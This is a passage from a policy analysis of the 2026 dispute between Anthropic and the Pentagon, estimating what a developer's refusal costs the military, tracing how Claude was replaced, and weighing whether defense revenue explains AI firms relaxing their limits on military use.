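### What a refusal costs the military

A rough formula covers the supply side of the claim:

loss = capability gap to the next-best supplier × time needed to switch × share of tasks affected

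The gap is how much less useful the next-best model is, expressed as a fraction. If time is measured in months, the result is measured in months of the military's total AI use.

Suppose one company's model handles a fifth of the military's AI work and the company withdraws. Suppose also that the next-best model is 10% less useful during the six months the military needs to adapt to it. The military would lose 0.10 × 6 × 0.20 = 0.12 months of AI work, which is less than four days.

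If every leading developer refuses the same fifth of the work, the military must either use models that anyone can download or train its own. If those models are 40% less useful and take three years to catch up, the loss is 0.40 × 36 months × 0.20, or 2.88 months, which is 24 times the loss in the previous case.

| Case | Gap | Months | Share of tasks | Loss in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer leaves and a rival takes over | 10% | 6 | 20% | 0.12 |
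| One developer's model stops overnight, with no substitute for three months | 100% | 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| All leading developers refuse | 40% | 36 | 20% | 2.88 |

These numbers are invented, but a collective refusal would cause a larger loss than a single firm's under any plausible figures. When one firm leaves, its closest rivals remain, so the gap is small and the switch is fairly quick. When they all leave, the gap is larger and the switch takes longer, and the formula multiplies the two. The effect of one firm's refusal therefore depends on what the others do, and if all its rivals have already refused, its refusal removes the last good substitute.

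The overnight case is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. If the developer gives notice and helps with a handover, it becomes the much less damaging case in which a rival takes over. The formula also assumes that the replacement is as good as the original once the switch is over. If the replacement is still worse at that point, the formula should also count the time until it catches up.

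Comparing a developer's model with no AI at all overstates what the military loses when that developer refuses, if a rival supplies a model instead. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. At 40 hours a week, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Sankar's company sells the software, so his figures may overstate the savings. But even on those figures, if a rival's model took 10% longer than Claude, the planner would need only another 24 minutes. The military would lose the full saving of 3,996 hours only if nobody supplied a model.

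By the same reasoning, if a substitute arrives within weeks, a lone refusal delays the use that the developer objected to by only weeks. A developer can keep its own model out of a weapon, which may matter to its staff and its conscience, but it can't claim both that its refusal kept the weapon out of the war and that it left the military no worse off.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused only two uses of its AI, domestic mass surveillance and entirely autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said at the time it did not intend to use AI for either. If that was true, the refusal affected almost no tasks and caused almost no loss. The disruption came from the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from all the other work, which Anthropic was willing to keep doing.

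That day, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, which raised the possibility that the leading firms would refuse the same two uses together. A few hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal. A joint refusal might not have lasted anyway. In Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), a defense official said Hegseth would "not hesitate" to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies' output. If every firm refused, the Act would help the government get existing models sooner. It would help less with future models, since the government would be relying on unwilling engineers to build them.

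### Project Maven after Google left

The longest test of whether another company will replace a developer that refuses began in June 2018, when Google confirmed that it would not renew its drone-footage contract under Project Maven. Palantir later took over the project. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Maven Smart System that resulted as a flagship part of NATO's intelligence and surveillance program. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven-related contracts with American security agencies had a potential value of more than $1 billion by 2026. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said American forces used the system in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days.

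Google's departure did not stop Maven. It is unclear whether the loss slowed the program, because there is no public comparison of what the software could do in 2019 with what it could have done if Google's engineers had stayed. Maven might have reached its present state a year earlier, or no sooner. A delay would matter more if China had been close behind in those years, but there is no public measure of how close it was.

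Google was also easy to replace. It finished the work it had agreed to do, which gave the Pentagon time to look for other contractors. The project used neural networks to label objects in images, and many firms could build such networks. A language model that thousands of analysts use every day would be harder to remove.

Mishra and colleagues date Project Maven to April 2017 and China's national AI development plan to July of that year, almost a year before Google's pledge. The pledge therefore can't have caused China's program, though it could in principle have helped it. The clearest effect of Google's refusal was that the Maven work passed from a company whose employees had objected to it to one whose chief executive thinks engineers have a duty to build targeting systems. This is good evidence for the developers' warning about less careful firms, but poor evidence for their warning about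 China, because another company took over the work.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was a harder test because in February 2026 it was one of only two large language models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one at the frontier, meaning among the most capable available. Defense One attributed this largely to Anthropic's models being the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which provides the biggest part of the Pentagon's cloud. Google, OpenAI and xAI had built their models mainly around other systems.

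People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool back onto those networks, and perhaps 12 months or more to replace the capability. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months. But a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the models themselves were simple to swap.

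Hegseth gave the department six months from early March to move off Anthropic's products. On March 17, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing those then in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some units moved sooner. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that a Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the corps would not use Claude in Maven. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on its classified networks. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, on August 31, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

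Michael gave reporters the 90% figure on September 10, 195 days after Trump's order of February 27. He said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The switch therefore took longer than the most optimistic forecast and slightly overran Hegseth's deadline, but it took much less time than the most pessimistic forecast.

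Michael's figure is plausible, but nobody outside the government has checked it. He led the talks with Anthropic and has a strong reason to report a smooth exit. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests to the model. In August, officials had already said that close to 100% of the military systems that once used Claude's government version had switched, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). They may have been rounding up, or counting something different from what Michael counted a month later. On October 11, Sankar said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He is better placed than most to know, but Palantir had to keep its biggest customer happy.

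The removal was also limited. In mid-July the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1 from the software they use for weapons and control systems. Within a month it told them to stand by, because the outcome depended on litigation. A contractor could therefore keep using Claude for some work while the Pentagon removed it from its own classified networks.

#### What the switch cost

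Reuters' interviews from March, carried by Air Force Times, give the best picture of the losses. Pentagon developers lost Claude Code, a widely used tool for writing software. Some staff lost agents they had built to search through large amounts of data, and one official said colleagues had gone back to searching by hand in Microsoft Excel. Claude Code had produced many of the prompts and workflows in Maven, according to two sources, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay replacing it because a settlement seemed likely. That prospect faded in September when a federal appeals court let the exclusion stand, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)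 reported.

Microsoft, which works with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. No public data shows whether that happened.

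The replacements are not clearly worse. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was "the best" and that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither man offered test results. The companies had released new models in between, so both accounts may have been accurate at the time.

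Some of the remaining inconvenience has little to do with Anthropic. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with Claude, what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the government's portal, which didn't let him build agents or connect a model to his inbox. An officer who can only paste text into a window gains little from an American model that is 10% better.

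The Pentagon also never had to manage without a model, because it kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran. The switch mostly meant months of extra work for engineers and users, which is a loss for a country at war but a much smaller one than losing a model overnight. The next switch should be faster. An official said in August that the department had installed a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, though that was an upgrade from an existing supplier and doesn't show that the Pentagon could replace a supplier that quickly.

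Michael said that depending on one model was a mistake with or without a dispute, because any company can fall behind the frontier. He had told Fortune (2026) in March that he wanted all the suppliers on the same terms because "I need redundancy". With that redundancy, the Pentagon would have much less reason to fear a refusal from any one company.

#### The exception at the NSA

A developer's refusal comes closest to causing a real loss in cyber operations. In the spring of 2026, less than two months after the break, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, kept using versions of it on what officials called an "experimental" basis. The agency tested, among other things, whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign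 networks. A recently departed official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

In the formula's terms, the gap to the next-best supplier was large for this task, at least for a while. But Anthropic had not refused the work. The Pentagon's ban threatened the government's access to Mythos, and the government kept that access by making an exception to its own rule. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to a later version. The reason is unclear because the government also restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's top models that month.

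The episode is the best support for the developers' argument. For a few months, one company may have a model that no rival can match on a task where a few months matter, so its refusal could make a difference. If Mythos's developer had refused to let the NSA use it at all, rivals would have needed time to catch up, and in the meantime China might have found flaws in American networks that the NSA had not yet repaired.

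### Which missing capabilities would help China

Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance gives up very little to China. Compiling files on Americans would not help the United States fight the Chinese navy. It might help catch Chinese spies, but agencies can investigate suspects without collecting everyone's data.

An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, but an autonomous drone that chooses its own targets can keep operating without the link. In a war over Taiwan, a side without autonomous drones could be at a serious disadvantage.

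Even so, refusing to supply a language model is only loosely connected to that danger. Kahn said in March that the Pentagon used Claude much like a chatbot, on top of existing software and with no connection to anything that could fire. A small program that recognizes vehicles in video may be more useful aboard a drone than a large model trained on text, and companies such as Anduril build weapons without needing Anthropic's permission. The administration's spending plans also show no sign that Anthropic's refusal is holding back American drones. Fudan University noted that the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of a Pentagon group working on autonomy from $225 million to $55 billion.

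### What is known about China's military AI

Mishra and colleagues write that in 2020 China's leaders affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as one of the goals for modernizing the country's military, the People's Liberation Army, by 2035. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, civilian companies and universities contribute to military projects.

Procurement records give the best public view of how this works, and they show that the PLA, like the Pentagon, now buys from many suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters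 of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies or institutions with no declared state ownership.

Chinese language models have been used for military work too. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations. Reuters, in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, from its rival Alibaba. This evidence shows more about what the PLA wants than what it has, because a tender is only a request and the military may never adopt a university's experiment. Secrecy hides both failures and successes, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese officers use these models any more effectively than the official who had to use GenAI.mil.

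The best-known case involves Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described using it to build ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. They adapted a small version of the model with about 100,000 military dialogue records. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science, but the paper does not establish that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. Reuters reported on the paper that November, days before Meta opened Llama to American security agencies.

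ChatBIT complicates both sides of the argument. Meta's rules already banned military use, and Meta said the PLA's use was unauthorized, which supports the view that usage policies restrain only the law-abiding. But Chinese researchers got the model because Meta had published it, not because an American company had refused to serve the Pentagon.

Unlike Chinese companies, American companies can legally refuse defense work, but CEPA leaves open whether this puts the United States at a strategic disadvantage. That depends mostly on how many American companies would refuse. Eight are willing to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so it doesn't need a law to get what China's military can demand. If all of them refused, the Pentagon would need a law to compel them, which the Defense Production Act partly provides.

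### The American lead and what sustains it

In August 2026, American experts estimated that China was perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models and probably years behind in making the chips to run them, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The estimate doesn't measure how quickly each country's military adopts the models. An army that installs a good model quickly can be ahead of one that spends a year certifying a better one.

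If every leading American developer withdrew, the military could lose most or all of the advantage it gets from American models' six-month lead, while the PLA kept access to China's models. The Pentagon would probably turn to open models, which anyone can download. Many of those now come from China, though Nvidia's Nemotron, which Sankar lists among the Pentagon's current models, is American. By contrast, when Anthropic alone left, the Pentagon could still buy from other companies at or near the frontier.

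Restricting Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips may help sustain the lead. Until November 19, these laboratories could rent Nvidia's chips in overseas data centers without importing them. The chip rule that took effect that day requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

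If Moonshot is right, computing power strongly affects how fast China advances. A delay of about six months per release is on a different scale from the four days of military work in the invented example, though the two can't be compared directly. The article's title points to another influence, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A usage policy for the American military doesn't change China's supply of chips or its ability to copy better models.

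The estimate is secondhand and comes from one company, and access may not disappear completely. Chinese developers might also use their chips more efficiently or buy more on the black market. Still, the estimate suggests that a government worried about losing its lead has more to gain from closing a gap in its chip rules than from removing two prohibitions from a contract. In August, before the rule, former Biden administration official Chris McGuire similarly complained that the Trump administration was loosening controls on China while using its harshest restrictions against Anthropic, an American company.

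### Norms, allies and recruitment

A refusal can also affect the rivalry in ways the formula leaves out. It might, for instance, encourage restraint abroad. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said Chinese officials seemed more interested in talks about AI than in talks about nuclear weapons or missile defense. He explained that they "realize there is a gap in capability" that may favor the United States. If he is right, China is responding more to American strength than to American restraint, and a refusal that seriously weakened the military could make talks less likely. A narrow refusal that others can work around would hardly change China's incentive to talk.

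Some allies may trust an American supplier more if it keeps limits on what it sells. But NATO relies on the Maven system, so its members also need to know that the models in it will keep working. The clearest threat to allies' trust in 2026 came from the US government, which barred foreigners from Mythos in June and lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that threats to cut off foreign access could push Europeans toward Chinese models. That shift would cede ground to China more literally than anything Anthropic did.

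Limits probably help AI developers recruit and keep staff, though the evidence is slight. Fortune reported that a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned in March over surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy. Sankar, who opposes limits, says that most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share the worldview of effective altruism, which he calls a "doomsday cult". Many people in that movement worry that AI could be catastrophic. If even half of those researchers share that worry, a country that wants to lead in AI has a reason not to drive them out of its best companies. Other engineers may prefer an employer that works with the military without conditions, but nobody seems to have counted them.

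The Fudan University analysis from June presents the Pentagon as determined to move fast. It does not read a refusal as a sign that America can't mobilize its own industry, though Chinese analysts could in theory do so. It observes that by using several suppliers, the military "dilutes the ability of any single company" to enforce its policies, and notes that Google can't veto lawful government decisions under its contract for classified work. Its main concern is that outsiders can't see how classified systems shape decisions, and it recommends clearer rules that neither companies nor the military would control alone.

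A single analysis from Fudan University, published in English, is a limited guide to what PLA planners think. They may be more interested in the six months the Pentagon spent changing models than in who won the argument. But the Fudan analysts recognized that one American company's refusal did not keep the American military from frontier AI for long, and the record of the replacement supports them. A Chinese planner who agreed would have no reason to relax and might well conclude that the PLA should speed up.

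## How much defense revenue explains the changes

The Pentagon replaced Claude in about six months, so China probably gains little when a single developer keeps its limits. That weakens the main reason developers have given publicly for dropping their limits, and critics have long suspected that the real reason was money.

### Motive and justification

Altman could want a Pentagon contract and still be right that democracies should lead in AI. But proof that greed motivated the changes would give readers reason to accept less on a company's word.

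A company's statement that national security requires it to drop a ban provides almost no evidence if the company would be about as likely to say so when it is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking the statement is as likely to be true as not. If the company would make it 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. A company that expects to profit might make the statement 80% of the time even when it is false, in which case the reader's confidence should rise only to about 53%.

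The discount applies only to claims that outsiders can't check, such as what classified work requires or how well an unreleased model performs. Readers can test Karp's claim about software and military power themselves, so the discount doesn't apply to it.

If companies loosened their limits mainly for defense revenue, they should have done so when Pentagon money became available. That money should be large compared with their other income, or they should have expected it to be. They should also lobby for bigger budgets and lighter oversight, and choose profit when it conflicts with security. Their choices in such conflicts are the most useful evidence, because a company that sincerely believed democracies needed its models might meet the other expectations too, since it would also sign contracts and lobby for the funds to pay for them.

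### What the contracts paid

The timing fits a revenue motive only loosely. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses 17 months before it announced its Pentagon contract. Anthropic made its exceptions 13 months before its own contract, and Google replaced its principles five months before. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) described much of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but said the relationship with Silicon Valley could become huge. A company that changed its rules for money in 2024 was therefore acting on revenue it expected later. By summer 2025, the prospects for that revenue looked better. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) suggested that a growing pool of Pentagon money for AI could be a key reason for the companies' interest.

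The CDAO awards of July 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each. A ceiling is the most a contract can pay, and the government commits money separately, as obligations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million when OpenAI won its contract. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists $1,999,998 each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be xAI, the fourth company on the Pentagon's list. Together, the four companies had about $8 million committed against $800 million in ceilings, or 1%.

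The best available measure of a young company's income is often its run rate, a year's revenue projected from recent sales. OpenAI's run rate was $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*.

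| | Run rate in 2025 | Full ceiling as a share | Ceiling spread over two years | Money committed at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.02% |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even the full ceiling was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. The share was probably highest for xAI, the youngest of the four companies.

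The Pentagon was slow to commit more. By March 31, 2026, it had extended OpenAI's contract by a year, to June 2027, and raised the amount committed by one dollar. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks. The public record may be incomplete because it can omit classified awards and sales through other contractors. The entries for the other three companies also date from August 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI won a separate one-year award from US Cyber Command for training on its AI platform. HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million, all of it committed, which is more than the Pentagon had committed under the better-known contract.

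Anthropic gave a far higher figure for its own defense business. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, told a court in March 2026 that the Pentagon's exclusion of the company would immediately cost it more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected defense contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That is 75 times what the Pentagon had committed when it awarded the contract. Indirect sales may explain part of the difference. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, notes that the military gets Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. The $150 million also included revenue that was only expected, and Anthropic had a reason to choose a high figure because it was trying to prove that the exclusion harmed it.

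Even so, $150 million was about 0.8% of Anthropic's revenue run rate, which had passed $19 billion by then. Fortune (2026) wrote that losing the $200 million contract was "not a huge blow" to a company of that size. The Pentagon's direct payments are too small to explain why OpenAI, Google or Anthropic changed its rules, unless the companies expected much more revenue to follow.

### What the companies agreed to do

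In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a lawsuit. In the July 2025 contracts, the four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to exchange information. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, said the documents appeared to be the first to spell out how closely the laboratories and the Pentagon work together.

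The work involves more than selling subscriptions, and a few senior engineers can cost a leading AI company $2 million a year, so the companies probably spent more on it than the Pentagon had committed to pay at the start. They may have done it to serve the country or as an investment. The investment would be reasonable because the law allows the Pentagon to follow a successful, competitively awarded prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition. The companies also learn what the military needs, which gives them an advantage over rivals outside the program.

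The contracts also called for the companies to forecast the risks of future AI models to help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The companies' motives matter a lot here because the Pentagon can't easily check a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet. A seller has reason to play down its own product's flaws and play up what a foreign rival might do. But it also knows more than anyone else about what it is building, so the Pentagon would lose information by not asking. The Pentagon could ask the companies for forecasts and pay someone else to check them.

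#### The disputed clause on refusals

One document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". If OpenAI had agreed to this, it would have been paid to remove its own safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the company agreed. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, the company objected, and the final contract leaves the phrase out.

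It is unclear whether the disputed text was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, 2026, both parties had signed an expanded contract with the same version number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed text was the executed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and said days afterward that the text was not final. The lawyer promised to send the correct document but gave no definite date. In the version that OpenAI signed on February 27, the matching section is entirely redacted. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

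The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't show what OpenAI sold. If OpenAI's account is correct, it turned down a request from a valuable customer, which is slight evidence against the view that it would agree to anything for revenue. Low refusal rates could mean that a model will rank targets for drone strikes, which the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to do, or that it will help with harmless public health work, which models have also refused. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to few safeguards or none.

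### Where the larger sums go

Toh and Ayoub estimate that the Pentagon's AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Their estimate rests on spending forecasts, and several of their examples are contract ceilings or plans, so a Brennan Center explainer overstates it by describing the sum as money the department has allocated since 2016. The Army's contract with Microsoft for augmented reality headsets was worth up to $22 billion but never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since reassigned it to Anduril. Congress has provided $25 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense shield in which AI is only one component. Palantir has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and the Air Force plans to spend about $9 billion on autonomous aircraft.

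These four examples total $66 billion, and none is mainly for language models. The true total may be higher than $75 billion, because intelligence agencies can keep their spending secret. But the estimate is little help in judging how much OpenAI or Anthropic could earn.

Google is better placed because it sells cloud computing. In 2022 it was one of four companies that won a shared Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, of which the department has so far awarded about $1 billion. Google's 2018 pledge against weapons was still in force at the time, so it had not kept the company out of the market, though Google may have feared that the pledge would lose it later contracts to Microsoft or Amazon.

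The revenue motive is clearest at Palantir and Anduril. Toh and Ayoub calculate that Palantir's annual defense revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril's from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. Both figures are small beside Lockheed Martin's $76 billion. But neither Palantir nor Anduril had a ban on weapons work to drop. Their revenue helps explain why Karp and Luckey argue as they do, but it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI came to agree with them.

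#### Lobbying

Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin spent more, $11.7 million, but that was only about 15 cents for every $1,000 of its defense revenue, compared with about $4.87 for Palantir and $1.86 for Anduril. Palantir's figure somewhat overstates its spending on defense matters, because the company also sells to civilian agencies and presumably lobbies about that work. Older contractors also gain influence from having spread their factories across many congressional districts, which lobbying totals don't measure. Anduril, which is based in California, has begun to do the same, with factories in Mississippi and Georgia.

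The developers of language models have mostly sought influence over how the government regulates AI. In August 2025, investors and companies, joined by OpenAI's cofounder Greg Brockman, created a political fund called Leading the Future to oppose candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". A few months earlier, the Army had commissioned four technology executives, one each from OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says the four will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub worry that the executives' advice could still increase demand for their employers' products.

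Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies argue that too much regulation endangers national security. If that argument succeeds, it is worth far more to them than a Pentagon contract, because a company that lawmakers consider essential to national defense has a stronger case against rules on its ordinary products, which bring in nearly all of its income. The companies' motive could therefore be commercial even if defense revenue stayed small.

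Newer suppliers also benefit from lighter oversight of prices. A 1962 law requires contractors to certify their costs on some contracts, which helps the military negotiate when only one company can supply what it needs. Congress has raised the contract value at which the requirement applies from $100,000 to $10 million and has exempted companies that don't usually work with the military. Toh and Ayoub cite TransDigm, a supplier of spare parts, which made $20.8 million in excess profits after avoiding the requirement on 95% of its contracts. An AI developer with the only model suited to a task would have similar bargaining power.

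### Gains that contract values miss

To work on classified systems, a company needs staff with security clearances and software that the government has approved for secret data. An agency or a contractor that is already cleared has to sponsor the company before it can get a clearance. A small first contract can therefore be valuable because it leads to clearances, which help the company win later work and keep out competitors that don't have them.

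The rest of the federal government is a much bigger customer than it appears from the 2025 contracts. It spends about $140 billion a year on technology, Fortune reported, though only a fraction goes to AI. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT for $1 per agency. A week later, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. In September, xAI undercut both at 42 cents per organization, according to GSA.

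Companies don't sell at these prices for the immediate revenue. Axios (2025) explained that the government's use of AI can influence how other industries use it, and people who learn to work with one model may want to keep it when the price rises. The strategy may have begun to work for Anthropic, whose run rate from public-sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramasamy.

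AI companies also sell to companies that work for the Pentagon. An aircraft maker, for example, might use a language model to write software for both military and civilian planes. Anthropic estimated that the exclusion could make it lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. Its executives estimated that it could lose billions of dollars across the whole business. A loss of $2 billion would have been about a tenth of its revenue run rate in March 2026, compared with less than 1% for the Pentagon business alone.

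In April, a federal appeals court described the harm more mildly, as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In any case, the contract dispute arose because Anthropic had sold to the Pentagon, and the estimate measures what a company can lose by angering the government, which may be much more than it gains by pleasing it.

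Sales through contractors can also expand a model's military use without the Pentagon paying its developer. In January 2026 the department launched a $100 million contest to build technology for directing drone swarms. One successful entrant, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use OpenAI's model to translate a commander's spoken orders into instructions that machines can follow.

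#### Goodwill and expectations

Under Trump, the federal government has repealed a requirement for AI companies to disclose safety test results, tried to block state AI laws and relaxed export controls on advanced chips. Most developers benefit from lighter regulation whether or not they allow weapons work, so hoping for it gives a company little reason to drop its own ban. A company has more reason to do so if officials reward or punish companies individually, as they did with Anthropic. DW lists Nvidia among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Nvidia needs export licenses to sell advanced chips in China, and those could be worth more to it than any Pentagon contract.

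Google dropped its list of forbidden AI applications 15 days after Trump's second inauguration, at which technology executives sat in front of the incoming cabinet. The timing suggests a connection, but it would be the same if Google had just finished a months-long review of its principles.

Investors also pay for revenue that companies don't have yet. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defense revenue the year before. Meta earns nothing directly when an agency downloads Llama, but it is working with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the "tides have turned" in the technology industry toward defense and that "it is not even day one" (quoted in *Booming Military Spending on AI Is a Windfall for Tech*, Tech Policy Press).

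The Pentagon accounted for a small part of Anthropic's value to investors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* put the company's value at $380 billion, about 20 times its annual revenue. At that ratio, $150 million in yearly sales to the Pentagon would account for only about $3 billion. Investors may have worried more about how the dispute would affect Anthropic's other customers.

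### When security and profit conflict

Anthropic is the main counterexample to the revenue explanation. Amodei says it gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off Chinese-linked firms, which is more than the maximum its Pentagon contract could have paid. The figure comes from the company, and Amodei did not say what period it covers or how much of it was only expected revenue.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cut those firms off. Chinese companies had been training their own models on Claude's answers, so the cutoff may have protected the product from copying. It also improved Anthropic's reputation in Washington, where the company was competing for government work and arguing for tighter controls on chips. A company that cared only about long-term profit might have made the same choice.

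Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to explain by profit. Amodei acknowledged in his February 26 statement that the department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and designate it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon said it planned neither of the uses Anthropic prohibited, so a company interested only in revenue could have signed, kept its customers, and expected little to change in practice.

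After the break, Anthropic offered to keep supplying the Pentagon "at nominal cost", with support from its engineers, during the fighting with Iran. This suggests that Anthropic cared less about the Pentagon's payments than about keeping its models in use, although the offer might also have helped it win back a customer. Anthropic also sued rather than simply accept the losses, but a company acting on principle has as much reason to fight a punishment as one acting for profit.

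#### Reputation and recruitment

Anthropic may have expected the refusal to improve its reputation. Many customers like the idea of a careful supplier, and AI researchers, who are scarce, may prefer to work for one. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from about $14 billion to more than $19 billion in a few weeks around the time of the dispute. The Decoder attributes the growth to strong demand for the company's models and products, particularly Claude Code. That demand would probably have grown without the dispute over weapons.

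Similar doubts arose over Mythos, the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Quartz noted that AI companies often talk up the risks of their own models, and that the announcement coincided with reports that Anthropic might go public later that year. A reputation for caution could be very valuable before a share sale. In court, however, Anthropic's executives said that the Pentagon's designation had damaged the company's reputation as a trusted partner and would make it more expensive to raise money. They had a legal reason to say so, but the fear was plausible because the company's own government had called it a security risk.

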